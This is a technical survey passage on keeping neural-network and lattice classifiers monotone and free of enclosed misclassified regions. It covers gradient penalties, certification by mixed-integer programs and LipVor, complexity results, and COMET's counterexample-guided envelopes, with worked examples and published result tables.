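Some lattice models cannot contain a pocket even without a monotonicity constraint. Inside one cell of the grid, multilinear interpolation makes the score linear along each axis, so the score crosses the threshold at most once when one feature varies and the others are fixed. For example, u(1 − v) + 0.4v is linear in u when v is fixed and linear in v when u is fixed.

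In a model with a single cell and linear calibrators, any one feature can be moved in at least one direction from a false positive without lowering the score, so the exclusion proof for monotone features works in that direction. For a false negative, the proof works in a direction that does not raise the score. Every error region is therefore open, although the direction of the path may differ between errors.

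In a single calibrated lattice, one feature is enough to rule out pockets if it has only two grid values and its calibrator never reverses direction, even if the calibrator bends. The score can then only rise, only fall or stay flat along that feature, whatever the rest of the lattice does. A pocket therefore requires every feature to have either at least three grid values or a calibrator that reverses direction.

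This covers many practical models, since Gupta and colleagues found that two grid values per feature often worked well. Seungil You and colleagues also tried making all calibrators monotone, including those for free features, to stabilize training. In a model with one two-valued lattice, monotone calibrators alone would exclude pockets, so an experiment on such a model would find none with or without constraints on the lattice.

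Simplex interpolation needs a slightly different argument, because the score's slope along an axis can change inside a cell. The method divides each cell into simplices (triangles, when there are two features), and the score is linear on each one. For any false positive, at least one corner of its simplex therefore has an equal or higher score, and every point on the straight line to that corner is also classified positive. If the lattice has only one cell, every corner lies on the edge of the domain, so the error is again open.

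With more grid values, a lattice can contain a pocket. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) notes that a lattice with enough of them can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. Suppose a lattice has four grid values for a monotone feature x and three for a free feature z, and that the threshold is 0.5:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
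| z = 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| z = 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| z = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the correct label is positive from x = 2⅓ upwards, where the score crosses the threshold in every row, then the 0.8 in the middle row creates a pocket of false positives around (1, 1). The 0.8 also violates monotonicity, because the next value in the row is 0.3.

Projection replaces 0.8 and 0.3 with their average, 0.55. Both values are now above the threshold, so the false positives run from the old pocket to the true boundary. If the first value had been 0.6, the average would have been 0.45 and the pocket would have disappeared. However, the boundary in the middle row would have moved from 2.33 to 2.11, creating a small open error. A single projection can therefore extend a pocket or remove it, depending on how far the error rises above the threshold.

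Later training can still correct the extended error. Suppose the data contain negatives near (2, 1) but none near (1, 1). A training step that lowers the value at (2, 1) from 0.55 to 0.41 puts the pair out of order again, and projection sets both to 0.48. This removes the error at (1, 1) even though no training example lies near it. Without the constraint, the examples near (2, 1) would have lowered the value there and left the pocket at (1, 1).

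A single cell can also contain a pocket if all its calibrators reverse direction. Suppose the calibrators for x and z each rise from 0 to 1 at the middle of the feature's range and then fall back to 0, and the lattice multiplies their outputs. The score then peaks in the centre and is zero at all four edges, so a threshold of 0.5 produces a positive region surrounded by negative predictions. Making the calibrator for x monotone extends that region to an edge.

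Stacking lattices does not by itself make pockets possible. You et al. prove that if multilinear lattices feed directly into another lattice and no two of them share a feature, the stack is equivalent to a single lattice. Pockets become possible when lattices share features. For features between 0 and 1, a first layer can compute x, 1 − x, z and 1 − z, and a second can multiply them. The product is 1/16 at the centre and zero at the edges, so a threshold of 0.05 encloses a positive region. If the model must be increasing in x, the constraint rules out the output 1 − x. Calibrators or linear layers between lattices also make pockets possible in an unconstrained model. The six-layer design of You et al. has only one layer of lattices, but without the constraint it could still contain pockets, because the linear layer before the lattices can feed the same feature into several inputs of one lattice.

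Limiting free features to two grid values can also remove errors that monotonicity allows. The earlier score h was monotone in the test result but wrongly accepted a narrow range of ages. In a single lattice with two grid values for age and a linear calibrator, the score is linear in age at any given test result, so the model can accept people above or below some age but not only those in the middle. If only people in a middle age range belong to the positive class, the model will misclassify some people, and the modeller will need a third grid value or a calibrator that reverses direction.

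## Gradient penalties at sampled points

Sign constraints and lattices make a network monotone by limiting the functions it can compute. A gradient penalty leaves the network unrestricted but raises the training loss when the score slopes the wrong way at a sampled point. The penalty is less likely to remove small misclassified pockets than other errors.

### The formula

Let p₁, …, p_N be the sampled points and S the set of monotone features. Training then minimizes

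data loss + γ · (1/N) · Σₖ Σ_{i in S} max(0, −∂f/∂xᵢ(pₖ))².

Each negative derivative adds its square to the penalty, and nonnegative derivatives add nothing. γ sets how much violations count relative to ordinary errors.

In the made-up GPA classifier, the score has slope −1 between GPAs of 2.7 and 3.5 and slope 1 everywhere else. A sampled GPA of 3.0 therefore adds 1 to the penalty, and a sampled GPA of 2.0 adds nothing. If the samples cover the scale from 0 to 4 evenly, a fifth of them fall between 2.7 and 3.5, so the average penalty is 0.2. Training can reduce the penalty by raising the negative weight from −2 towards −1, where the score becomes flat in that interval. The pocket disappears earlier, at a weight of −1.625, because the score no longer falls below the threshold of 2.2. The score still decreases between 2.7 and 3.5 at that weight, so a soft constraint can remove a pocket without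 making the score monotone.

The penalty is popular because it takes only a few lines of code:

```
for each batch:
    p ← points at which to check the slopes
    g ← derivatives of f at p with respect to the monotone features
    penalty ← average over p of the sum of max(0, −g)²
    W ← W − learning_rate × gradient of (data loss + γ × penalty)
```

Deep-learning toolkits use automatic differentiation to compute the derivatives of any function built from their standard operations. The software that adjusts the weights can therefore also compute the slopes, whatever the network's design.

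Comparing neighbouring points is even simpler when the score has only one input. *GC-ART* (2026) describes an image classifier that first adjusts brightness with a learned curve. Its penalty evaluates the curve at 32 evenly spaced points and adds up the drops from each point to the next. The paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee monotonicity.

### From monotonicity hints to derivatives

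The idea goes back to *Monotonicity Hints* (1996), in which Sill and Abu-Mostafa used pairs of inputs instead of derivatives. They generated a random input, changed one feature in the direction that should raise the score, and penalized the square of any drop.

They tested this on 666 credit-card applicants, using six numeric features whose meanings were confidential. To choose a direction for each feature, they trained a linear classifier and looked at the signs of its weights. They then generated 500 pairs per feature, or 3,000 in total. Over 200 random splits of the data, the average test errors were as follows:

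| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 23.7% |
| Ordinary network | 24.6% |
| Ordinary network, stopped early | 23.4% |
| Network with monotonicity hints | 21.8% |

The network trained with hints made about three fewer errors on the 116 test applicants than the ordinary network. Monotonicity violations had increased with overfitting during ordinary training, so the hints may have removed errors caused by fitting noise. Some of those errors could have been in misclassified pockets, but Sill and Abu-Mostafa did not examine where they occurred.

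On new pairs, the average squared drop fell from 0.0051 to 0.00002. When Sill introduced his min-max network, he wrote that the hints enforce monotonicity only approximately.

Comparing scores at two points can detect different violations from checking derivatives at sampled points. In the GPA classifier, the score is 2.6 at a GPA of 2.6 and 2.4 at a GPA of 4.0, so comparing the two detects a violation even though the slope is positive at both points. Comparing GPAs of 2.0 and 3.7, which have scores of 2.0 and 2.1, misses the dip between them, but a derivative sampled where the score is falling would detect it.

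*How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* replaced the pairs with derivatives at the training examples. Its original formula does not square the violations, and it adds the derivatives for all monotone features before checking the sign. If a score rises with slope 3 in one feature and falls with slope 2 in another, the sum is positive, so the penalty is zero. *WTNN* (2025), which adapts the method to a survival model for vehicles, avoids this by checking each derivative separately.

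The 2019 paper compares its penalty with a deep lattice network on census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The penalized network trained in about 6 minutes, compared with 93 minutes for the lattice network. It ranked a random high earner above a random low earner 90.8% of the time, and the lattice network did so 91.7% of the time. But when education increased across its whole range with the other features fixed, the penalized network's score never fell for 85.6% of people, compared with 100% for the lattice network.

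The paper suggests that some of the remaining violations reflect real patterns, citing a correlation of only 0.33 between education and income. This is weak evidence, since a noisy relationship can have a low correlation and still be monotone.

Too large a penalty can flatten the score, because a constant score never violates monotonicity. This happened in the paper's artificial example.

### Where the samples fall

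Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Monotonicity Regularization*, showed that the choice of sampled points largely determines where the network becomes monotone. They compared three choices:

- the training examples, as in the 2019 paper;
- random points spread uniformly over the domain, as Liu and colleagues had used;
- mixtures of the two.

Training examples cover only the region where data are common. Random points miss this region when there are many features. One reason is that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its surface. In a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, the fraction of the volume farther than r from the centre is 1 − rⁿ. For r = 0.95, this is about 10% in two dimensions but 99.4% in 100 dimensions, where almost every random point therefore lies in a thin outer shell.

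The other reason is that features depend on one another, so real records occupy a small part of the domain. A random point may combine an age of 20 with 30 years of employment. With many features, nearly all random points are impossible in this way, and monotonicity at those points matters little to real applicants.

Monteiro and colleagues mix two points a and b as λa + (1 − λ)b, with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They draw both points from a pool that is half training examples and half random points, so about a quarter of the pairs join two training examples and half join a training example to a random point. In *Not Too Close and Not Too Far*, the 2021 workshop version of the paper, they explain that pairs of training examples fill the gaps between examples, while the mixed pairs reach from the data towards the edges of the domain.

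The ball also shows why mixing helps. In 100 dimensions, if each random point moves to a random position on the line between itself and the centre, only about 4% of the points stay farther than 0.95 from the centre, and the rest spread through the interior.

Monteiro and colleagues trained networks on COMPAS (13 features), a loan dataset (33) and the blog-comment dataset (280). They set γ to 10,000 and repeated each experiment 20 times. The table shows the average share of points where the score had the wrong slope in at least one monotone feature.

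| Dataset | Points checked | No penalty | Penalty on random points | Penalty on training data | Penalty on mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Random | 55.45% | 0.01% | 6.41% | 0.00% |
| COMPAS | Test data | 92.84% | 2.16% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Loans | Random | 99.11% | 0.00% | 14.47% | 0.00% |
| Loans | Test data | 100.00% | 6.94% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Blog comments | Random | 76.17% | 0.05% | 3.86% | 0.00% |
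| Blog comments | Test data | 76.29% | 78.99% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The problem is clearest on the blog dataset, which has the most features. Penalizing gradients at random points removed nearly all violations at other random points but had no measurable effect on violations at real examples.

They also generated artificial data with up to 500 features and tested the networks on data from a shifted distribution. With 500 features, penalizing mixtures again worked best, leaving a violation rate of 0.42% on the shifted data, compared with 5.57% after penalizing training examples and 19.90% after penalizing random points.

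Unlike most of the earlier comparisons, these experiments included an unconstrained network. On COMPAS, the only classification task, its test accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 68.0% to 68.3% for the penalized networks. On the loan data, the typical prediction error rose from 0.221 without a penalty to about 0.229 with one. Monteiro and colleagues consider the differences insignificant, although the loan increase is larger than the uncertainty they report. The penalized networks lost little accuracy, even though the unconstrained ones had violated monotonicity on most of the real examples.

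The same paper also applies a penalty inside image classifiers. The method assigns each class a group of internal features, and the penalty encourages that class's output to respond most strongly to its own group. If an image activates all the groups about equally, the classifier flags it as suspicious.

Monteiro and colleagues tested this on images they had altered to cause errors. For small photographs, the method ranked an altered image as more suspicious than an ordinary one 79% of the time, compared with 67% without the penalty. The penalty helps detect errors but does not rule out misclassified pockets, because the outputs need not be monotone in the pixels.

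### Departures from a reference trend

*DIM* objects that earlier penalties lack a reference for what counts as a violation, and it uses a straight line as that reference. For each batch and each monotone feature, the method works as follows:

1. Fit a line to the network's predictions as a function of the feature.
2. Sort the examples by prediction, from lowest to highest.
3. From each example to the next, compare the rise in the prediction with the rise in the line.
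4. If the prediction rises by less than the line, penalize the square of the shortfall.

Monotonicity can be checked without a reference line, since any fall in the score is a violation. With the line, the penalty no longer measures only violations of monotonicity. It also penalizes a monotone curve that rises steeply and then levels off, because the flat part rises more slowly than the line. *DIM* acknowledges that a linear reference can introduce bias when the true relationship is curved.

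The penalty can also be zero when the predictions are not monotone. For example, if a feature has the values 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 1, 3 and 2, the fitted line has a slope of 0.5. Sorted by prediction, the feature values are 1, 3 and 2. At the first step, the line and the prediction both rise by 1. At the second, the line falls by 0.5 and the prediction rises by 1. The prediction never rises by less than the line does, so there is no shortfall, even though the prediction falls from 3 to 2 as the feature rises from 2 to 3.

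The comparison also leaves out the free features, which may differ between examples, so a low *DIM* penalty does not indicate partial monotonicity.

*DIM* reports experiments on 5,000 artificial examples and on ride-hailing trips between 67,498 pairs of districts in Chicago. In the Chicago data, the number of trips should rise with five features, including job density and the number of commuters. The experiments used four network designs and five penalty weights, and constrained one feature at a time.

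With the best weight for each case, the mean squared error fell by up to 20% on the artificial data and 36% on the Chicago data. But choosing the best of five results makes an improvement likely even if the penalty has no effect. In the full Chicago results, the error was lower with the penalty than without it in only 56 of 100 cases. The convolutional and five-layer networks account for 42 of these, and the two smaller networks improved in only 14 of their 50 cases. The results include only one unpenalized error for each network design, so an unusually good or bad baseline could explain much of this pattern.

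Both tasks involve predicting a number, and *DIM* gives no violation rates. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about pockets in classifiers.

### The chance of sampling a pocket

A gradient penalty acts directly on a violation only if a sample lands in it. Suppose violations occupy a fraction v of the domain. One uniform random sample misses them with probability 1 − v, so n independent samples hit them at least once with probability

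1 − (1 − v)ⁿ.

For v = 10⁻⁶ and n = 100,000, the chance is about 10%. A 95% chance requires about 3 million samples. Monteiro and colleagues drew 1,024 points at each training step, so reaching that number would take about 2,900 steps. A long training run can therefore sample violations of this size, although one hit may not be enough to remove them permanently.

The number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of features. A disc of radius 0.1 covers 3.1% of a unit square, but a ball of the same radius fills about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a ten-dimensional unit cube. At 1,024 samples per step, it would take more than 11 million steps to have a 95% chance of sampling a point inside that ball.

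The region where the score falls can also be much smaller than the pocket. Suppose false positives cover a tenth of a feature's range, the score is constant across them, and it then drops below the threshold over a thousandth of the range. Only samples in that narrow drop add a penalty, because the slope inside the pocket is zero. The pairs of Sill and Abu-Mostafa work better here, because a pair with one point in the pocket and the other just beyond it reveals the drop.

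Penalty points sampled from the training data will rarely fall in a misclassified pocket, because pockets are most likely to remain after training where there are few examples. Mixtures of training examples fill some of these gaps, but they still have to fall where the classifier violates monotonicity.

Increasing the penalty weight γ doesn't help if none of the sampled points falls where monotonicity is violated, because the average penalty over the sample is then zero whatever the weight. Seow (2026), in *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, proves that a penalized training problem approaches the exactly constrained one as the penalty weight grows, but the proof uses the expected penalty over the whole domain, which is zero only if there are no violations.

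These calculations may be too pessimistic, because changing a network's weights at one point also changes its score elsewhere. On COMPAS, penalizing only the training examples reduced the violation rate at random points from 55% to 6%. A penalty could therefore remove some pockets where it was never applied. We can't tell from the measured rates how often this happens, because Monteiro and colleagues checked 10,000 random points per network, and a sample of that size would almost always miss a violation that fills a millionth of the domain.

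Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, train a decision tree to imitate a classifier and use a logic solver to find a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity in the tree. They then check whether the pair also violates it in the classifier. If not, they use the pair to improve the tree. In tests on 90 models, this directed search could find violations more effectively than random testing. If the tree is monotone, the search finds nothing, but the classifier may still contain a violation that the tree failed to copy. Ruling out violations in a penalized network requires a proof, such as the one in *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks*.

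## Certified monotonic networks: training, then proof

A gradient penalty applies only at sampled points, so however many there are, the score may still fall between them and enclose a misclassified point. Liu and colleagues therefore train an ordinary ReLU network with a penalty, then compute a lower bound on its slopes over the whole domain. They accept the network only if the bound is not negative, which proves that the network is monotonic.

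### The lowest slope of a ReLU network

Take a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

At any input, each unit is either on and outputs its weighted sum, or off and outputs zero. Each unit that is on adds aᵢwᵢⱼ to the slope of the score in feature j, and the others add nothing. The slope depends only on which units are on, so it has a finite number of possible values.

For example, let x be a single feature between 0 and 1, and let

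f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 0.2) − ReLU(x − 0.6).

The unit with the negative weight turns on at 0.6, where the other unit is already on, so the slope is never −1, as it would be if that unit were on alone. The slope is 0 below 0.2, 2 between 0.2 and 0.6, and 1 above 0.6, so the score is monotone.

To find the lowest slope that really occurs, Liu and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a variable zᵢ, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Two constraints link it to the input:

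wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ uᵢ·zᵢ and wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≥ lᵢ·(1 − zᵢ).

Here uᵢ and lᵢ are the highest and lowest values the weighted sum can reach in the domain. zᵢ must be 1 when the sum is positive and 0 when it is negative. The program minimizes Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼzᵢ over all inputs in the domain and all monotone features j.

A solver usually starts by letting each zᵢ take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem easy, but the minimum it finds can be too low. In the example, it is −1/3, at x = 0.2. The solver then splits the problem into cases. If the unit that turns on at 0.2 is on, the slope is at least 1. If it is off, x is at most 0.2, so the other unit is off too and the slope is 0. The true minimum is therefore 0, and the network passes.

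The number of cases can double with each unit, but the solver can stop once its lower bound reaches zero. That completes the proof, even if the exact minimum is unknown. If time runs out while the bound is negative, the result is inconclusive.

When a weighted sum is exactly zero, the constraints allow zᵢ to be either 0 or 1. If two units switch at exactly the same inputs, the program can treat one as on and the other as off there, and so find a negative slope that the network never has. A monotone network can therefore fail the check, but passing still proves that a network is monotone.

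### The training loop

Liu and colleagues start with a penalty weight γ of 1. If the trained network fails the check, they multiply γ by ten and train again. The lowest slope generally rose with γ in their tests, but nothing guarantees that the loop ends with a useful network.

They found that the plain penalty always left the lowest slope slightly below zero, probably because a squared penalty has almost no effect on slopes close to zero, so the data loss outweighs it there. They therefore added a small margin b, but the formula they print, max(b, −slope)², is constant for every slope above −b, so it would not push the slope up to zero. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* uses max(0, ε − slope), which pushes the slope up until it reaches the margin ε.

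The check detects small pockets much better than sampling does. However small a pocket is, the score must fall somewhere as a monotone feature rises, so the lowest slope is negative and the network fails the check.

Increasing γ after the solver detects a violation does not directly repair it if the samples keep missing it. The solver can also return the input where the slope is lowest, but the published loop uses only the bound. Penalizing the network at that input would be more direct, and *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* does train on counterexamples from a solver.

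### Splitting a deep network into pairs of layers

With several hidden layers, the slope is a sum over every path from the feature to the output. A path contributes only if all its units are on, so the program needs an extra variable for each path. Three hidden layers of 20 units each have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 paths. Liu and colleagues say that solvers would fail to finish on a network of this size within a time limit such as an hour.

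The method instead divides the network into consecutive pairs of layers and checks each pair separately. If every pair is monotone, so is the whole network. Each check needs on/off variables only for the units in that pair.

Checking single layers would be simpler still but would amount to requiring non-negative weights. Within a pair of layers, negative weights can cancel, as in the earlier example −ReLU(5 − x). The certified networks relied heavily on this cancellation. In one, 42,972 of 100,000 paths had a negative product of weights, so the signs of the weights alone could not have proved it monotone.

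Checking each pair separately rejects some monotone networks. If one pair computes −x and the next negates that result, the whole network computes x, but both pairs fail. Liu and colleagues therefore penalize violations in each pair during training, which steers the network towards functions that can pass the check. Each pair must also pass on a whole box of possible inputs, calculated from the limits of the previous pair's output. A violation anywhere in that box fails the network, even at an input that may never occur.

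In the second layer of each pair, half the units are not connected to the monotone features, so they can respond to the free features in any way. The monotonicity constraint applies only to the other half.

### COMPAS and the other datasets

The hidden violation described at the start comes from the COMPAS data, which cover 6,172 people arrested in Florida. The four monotone features are prior adult convictions, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours and other convictions.

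On COMPAS and three other datasets, Liu and colleagues compared the certified networks with other monotone models, including XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The figures for blog comments are root mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Monotone features | Certified network | Deep lattice network | Non-negative weights | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
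| COMPAS | 4 of 13 | 68.8% | 67.9% | 67.3% | 68.5% |
| Loan default | 5 of 28 | 65.2% | 65.1% | 65.1% | 63.7% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 of 4, plus an image | 66.3% | 65.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| Blog comments | 8 of 276 | 0.158 | 0.161 | 0.168 | 0.176 |

The certified networks performed best on every dataset, but mostly by small margins. On COMPAS, they correctly classified about four more of the 1,235 test cases than XGBoost did. The X-ray result depended on training the image-processing part of the network together with the rest. When Liu and colleagues froze that part, accuracy fell to 62.3%, below every other method. None of the comparisons includes an unconstrained neural network, so they do not show how the constraint affected performance.

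Newer designs have since surpassed these 2020 results. In the 2025 comparison by Sartor and colleagues, both their own network and a plain sigmoid network with non-negative weights were more accurate on COMPAS than the certified network. Accuracy is therefore no longer a strong reason to prefer certification. Its main remaining advantage is that it can check an already trained network.

### Covering the domain with LipVor

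Liu and colleagues designed their method for piecewise-linear networks, though they also describe an extension to smooth activations. LipVor, the algorithm in *A mathematical certification*, works directly with smooth activations such as tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1.

If the slope is c at some point and changes by at most L per unit of distance, it stays positive within a distance c/L. Each sampled point therefore has a ball around it in which the score must rise. The remaining task is to show that these balls cover the whole domain.

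LipVor does this with a Voronoi diagram, which divides the domain into one cell per sampled point. Each cell contains every input closer to its point than to any other sampled point. Cells have flat sides, so the input farthest from the cell's point is at a corner. If each ball extends past all the corners of its cell, the balls cover the domain.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Compute the slope at each sampled point. If it is below a small positive number ε, report a counterexample.
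2. Build the Voronoi diagram and check whether each ball covers its cell.
3. If some cells are not covered, add a far corner of one of them as a new point and repeat.

The slope has to be at least ε because a ball's radius shrinks to zero as the slope approaches zero. LipVor therefore cannot certify a score that is flat anywhere, even though a flat score is monotone.

L comes from a formula that multiplies the sizes of the weight matrices. The formula always gives a valid upper limit on how fast the slope changes, but that limit can be much too high, especially in deep networks. If every matrix has size 2 and the activation's derivatives are at most 1, the formula gives 4 for one layer, 24 for two and 112 for three, so every ball's radius would be 28 times smaller with three layers than with one.

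The first experiment used 30 noisy measurements from a simulated rod whose ends become steadily hotter. The temperature at each position should rise with time. The network had two inputs and ten hidden units, and training included a penalty at the data points. This was enough for certification in most runs, but the paper presents a run in which it was not. LipVor found the first counterexample after 22 iterations. After 700, it had found 36 and certified 66.2% of the domain. After further training with a penalty at the counterexamples, LipVor certified the whole domain in 581 iterations.

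The mean error on test data fell from 0.0166 to 0.0158 after the repair, but the test set contained only six of the 30 measurements.

In the second experiment, a network predicted the overall ratings of 488 job candidates from four psychometric scores, all treated as monotone. The network had two hidden layers of five units, and L was only 0.91. LipVor certified the network as monotone in 423 iterations. Neither experiment involved classification, so there were no misclassified regions to examine.

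The number of points needed grows very quickly with the number of features. For the job-candidate network, LipVor's worst-case formula gives about 34,000 iterations, though LipVor used only 423. With ten features and the same ε and L, the formula gives about 4.4 trillion. The real number would probably be lower, but if the slope were 0.1 at every sampled point, each ball would have a radius of 0.11, and it would take at least 1.5 billion of them to cover the ten-dimensional unit cube.

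### How hard the check is

Checking monotonicity is difficult for any method. Wurm proved that it is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, which makes it exactly as hard as verifying an interval property, that is, proving that a network's outputs stay within given limits for every input in a given region. Verification tools already do this to show that small changes to an image cannot alter its label, so developers can use the same solvers for monotonicity once they have written a program to convert one problem into the other.

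Wurm's proof, which turns a logical formula into a network, also shows why sampling can fail so badly. He first builds a small ReLU network g(z) that is positive only if rounding z to zeros and ones gives an assignment that satisfies every clause of the formula. Adding an input t between 0 and 1 gives the output

ReLU(g(z) − t).

As t rises, the output stays at zero where g(z) is zero and falls where g(z) is positive. The network therefore violates monotonicity exactly when the formula has a solution.

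A network encoding a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only about 1,200 units. If the formula has a single solution, the violations occupy less than 10⁻³⁰ of the unit cube. Random sampling would essentially never find them, and no known method is fast on every such network. Networks trained on real data may be much easier to check, since nobody designed them to hide a violation.

For sigmoid networks, Wurm shows that the check is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomial equations and inequalities is true for all real numbers. Computer scientists generally believe, but have not proved, that this problem is harder than any in co-NP. In a ReLU network, finding a violation is an easy linear problem once you have a list of the units that are on. Sigmoid units have no such on/off pattern. In Wurm's view, this explains why monotonicity checkers either handle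 only piecewise-linear networks or leave some cases undecided. LipVor, for example, cannot settle cases where the slope lies between 0 and ε.

To rule out pockets, only the prediction has to be monotone, so one could check the prediction and ignore dips in the score that don't change it. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that this check is also co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. The proof uses two copies of the network, one for each input in a comparison, to test whether the lower input can be classified positive while the higher one is classified negative. In a mixed-integer program, this takes one on/off variable per unit in each copy, or 120 for three hidden layers of 20 units. That is far fewer than the 8,000 paths in the slope calculation, although the worst case is still exponential.

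Exact certification suits small networks. Liu and colleagues checked a pair of layers with 100 hidden units in under 4 seconds on a machine with 48 processor cores. They consider an exact solution impractical when there are too many integer variables, for example 1,000. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that an earlier exact method for bounding all of a network's derivatives together was limited to tens of units.

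Their own method gives up exactness for speed. It passes upper and lower limits on the derivatives back through the network, layer by layer, and they use it to analyse monotonicity among other things. Take the score 2·ReLU(x − 0.2) − ReLU(x − 0.6) as an example. Between 0 and 1, each unit may be on or off, so the simplest limits allow a slope as low as −1 and can't prove that the score is monotone. Between 0 and 0.5, the unit with the negative weight is always off, so the slope is at least 0. Between 0.5 and 1, the other unit is always on, so the slope is at least 1. Together, these two limits prove that the score is monotone between 0 and 1.

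Shi and colleagues use tighter limits than these, and their method can handle practical image networks. But it is designed for a small region around one input, where most units stay either on or off. Certifying a large domain may require dividing it into many such regions. Halving the range of each of the 13 COMPAS features would give 8,192 boxes.

### What a certificate covers

The exclusion proof holds in full within a certified box, so the box contains no pockets. Open error regions can remain, and so can errors enclosed in the free features. In the X-ray task, for example, the predicted risk of disease could only rise with age and the number of follow-up examinations. Among patients who match in both, the network could still misclassify one image while correctly classifying every similar image.

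The certificate must also cover the features being searched for pockets. Liu and colleagues trained networks to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits and made the output monotone in two internal units. These networks made fewer errors on deliberately altered images than networks without the constraint, and about as many on ordinary images. But the layers between the pixels and those two units were unconstrained, so the networks could still have pockets among the images even with a valid certificate for the final layers.

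A certificate's guarantee applies only inside the box of inputs it covers. The made-up GPA classifier has a pocket between 3.2 and 3.8, but its score rises steadily for GPAs from 0 to 2.7, so it would pass a check on that range. It would also pass between 3.5 and 4, even though that range contains part of the pocket. The errors from 3.5 to 3.8 count as open in this smaller box because they reach its edge, but they are enclosed on the full scale.

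The choice of domain therefore matters to anyone who relies on a certificate. *A mathematical certification* suggests that certificates could let banks use ordinary neural networks under European rules, which require plausible and intuitive estimates from internal rating models. But if a bank certifies a model only for incomes up to €200,000, the certificate does not cover an applicant who earns €250,000.

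A simple remedy is to replace any value outside the certified range with the nearest value inside it before computing the score. This never reverses the order of two inputs, so the complete model is monotone for all inputs. The model then gives the applicant with €250,000 the same score as an otherwise identical applicant with €200,000.

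## COMET: counterexamples and a corrected output

Aishwarya Sivaraman and three colleagues introduced COMET in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*. COMET keeps a non-monotone network and corrects its score each time it is used, whereas developers have to retrain a network that fails certification. The tool has two parts, which work separately or together. One replaces the network's score with the value of a monotone envelope, which makes the output exactly monotone. The other retrains the network on violations, which makes them rarer but does not rule them out.

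### Searching from one input

A counterexample is a pair of inputs that differ only in one monotone feature, where the input with the higher value gets the lower score. COMET looks for counterexamples with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions and linear inequalities has a solution. For a ReLU unit with weighted sum y and output z, the conditions are that z = y if y > 0 and z = 0 if y ≤ 0. Given enough time, the solver finds a counterexample whenever one exists. COMET uses a version that can also maximize a quantity, so it can find the worst violation.

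Checking a whole network requires searching over pairs of inputs. Correcting one prediction is easier, because one input of the pair is already known and the solver only varies the monotone features of the other. On a dataset of car fuel economy, finding the worst pair for a single monotone feature took 48 minutes, while correcting one prediction added only a few seconds.

### The upper and lower envelopes

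Let S be the set of monotone features. The upper envelope of a score f is

fᵘ(x) = max f(x′) over all x′ with x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ for i in S and x′ₖ = xₖ for k outside S,

and the lower envelope is

fˡ(x) = min f(x′) over all x′ with x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for i in S and x′ₖ = xₖ for k outside S.

The upper envelope gives each applicant x the highest score of anyone who is no better in the monotone features and identical in the rest. The lower envelope gives x the lowest score of anyone who is no worse in the monotone features and identical in the rest. Both comparisons include x itself, so fˡ(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ fᵘ(x). If f is already monotone, both envelopes equal f.

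Raising a monotone feature adds candidates to the maximum and removes candidates from the minimum, so neither fᵘ nor fˡ can fall. Both envelopes are therefore exactly monotone, however much the network itself violates monotonicity.

With several monotone features, the solver has to vary them all at once. Suppose there are two monotone features and a system searches along each one separately. From the input (7, 5), it checks inputs such as (1, 5) and (7, 2) but never (3, 3), which is lower in both features. From (3, 5), it finds (3, 3). If (3, 3) has the highest score of all these inputs, the corrected score is higher at (3, 5) than at (7, 5), which violates monotonicity.

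### What each envelope does to a pocket

In the planted two-feature classifier, the false positives around (0.2, 0.5) form a pocket. The correct label is negative below x = 0.5, the threshold is 0, and only x is monotone. Along the line z = 0.5, the envelopes have these values:

| x | Correct label | Network's score | Lower envelope | Upper envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | negative | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
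| 0.20 | negative | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.33 | negative | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.45 | negative | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | positive | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The lower envelope removes the pocket because the network's score falls to −0.15 at x values above the pocket. It leaves the decision boundary at x = 0.5 because the score rises steadily from there.

The upper envelope carries the peak score of 0.30 to every higher x. For each z in the pocket, from about 0.4405 to 0.5595, the false positives therefore extend from the pocket's left edge to the true boundary at x = 0.5. Adding up these widths gives an error area of 0.0403, about 3.6 times the original pocket's 0.0113.

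The lower envelope removes false-positive pockets of any shape. Raising x from any point inside such a pocket eventually reaches correctly classified negatives, whose scores are below the threshold. The minimum score over higher x is therefore also below the threshold, so the prediction at the starting point becomes negative.

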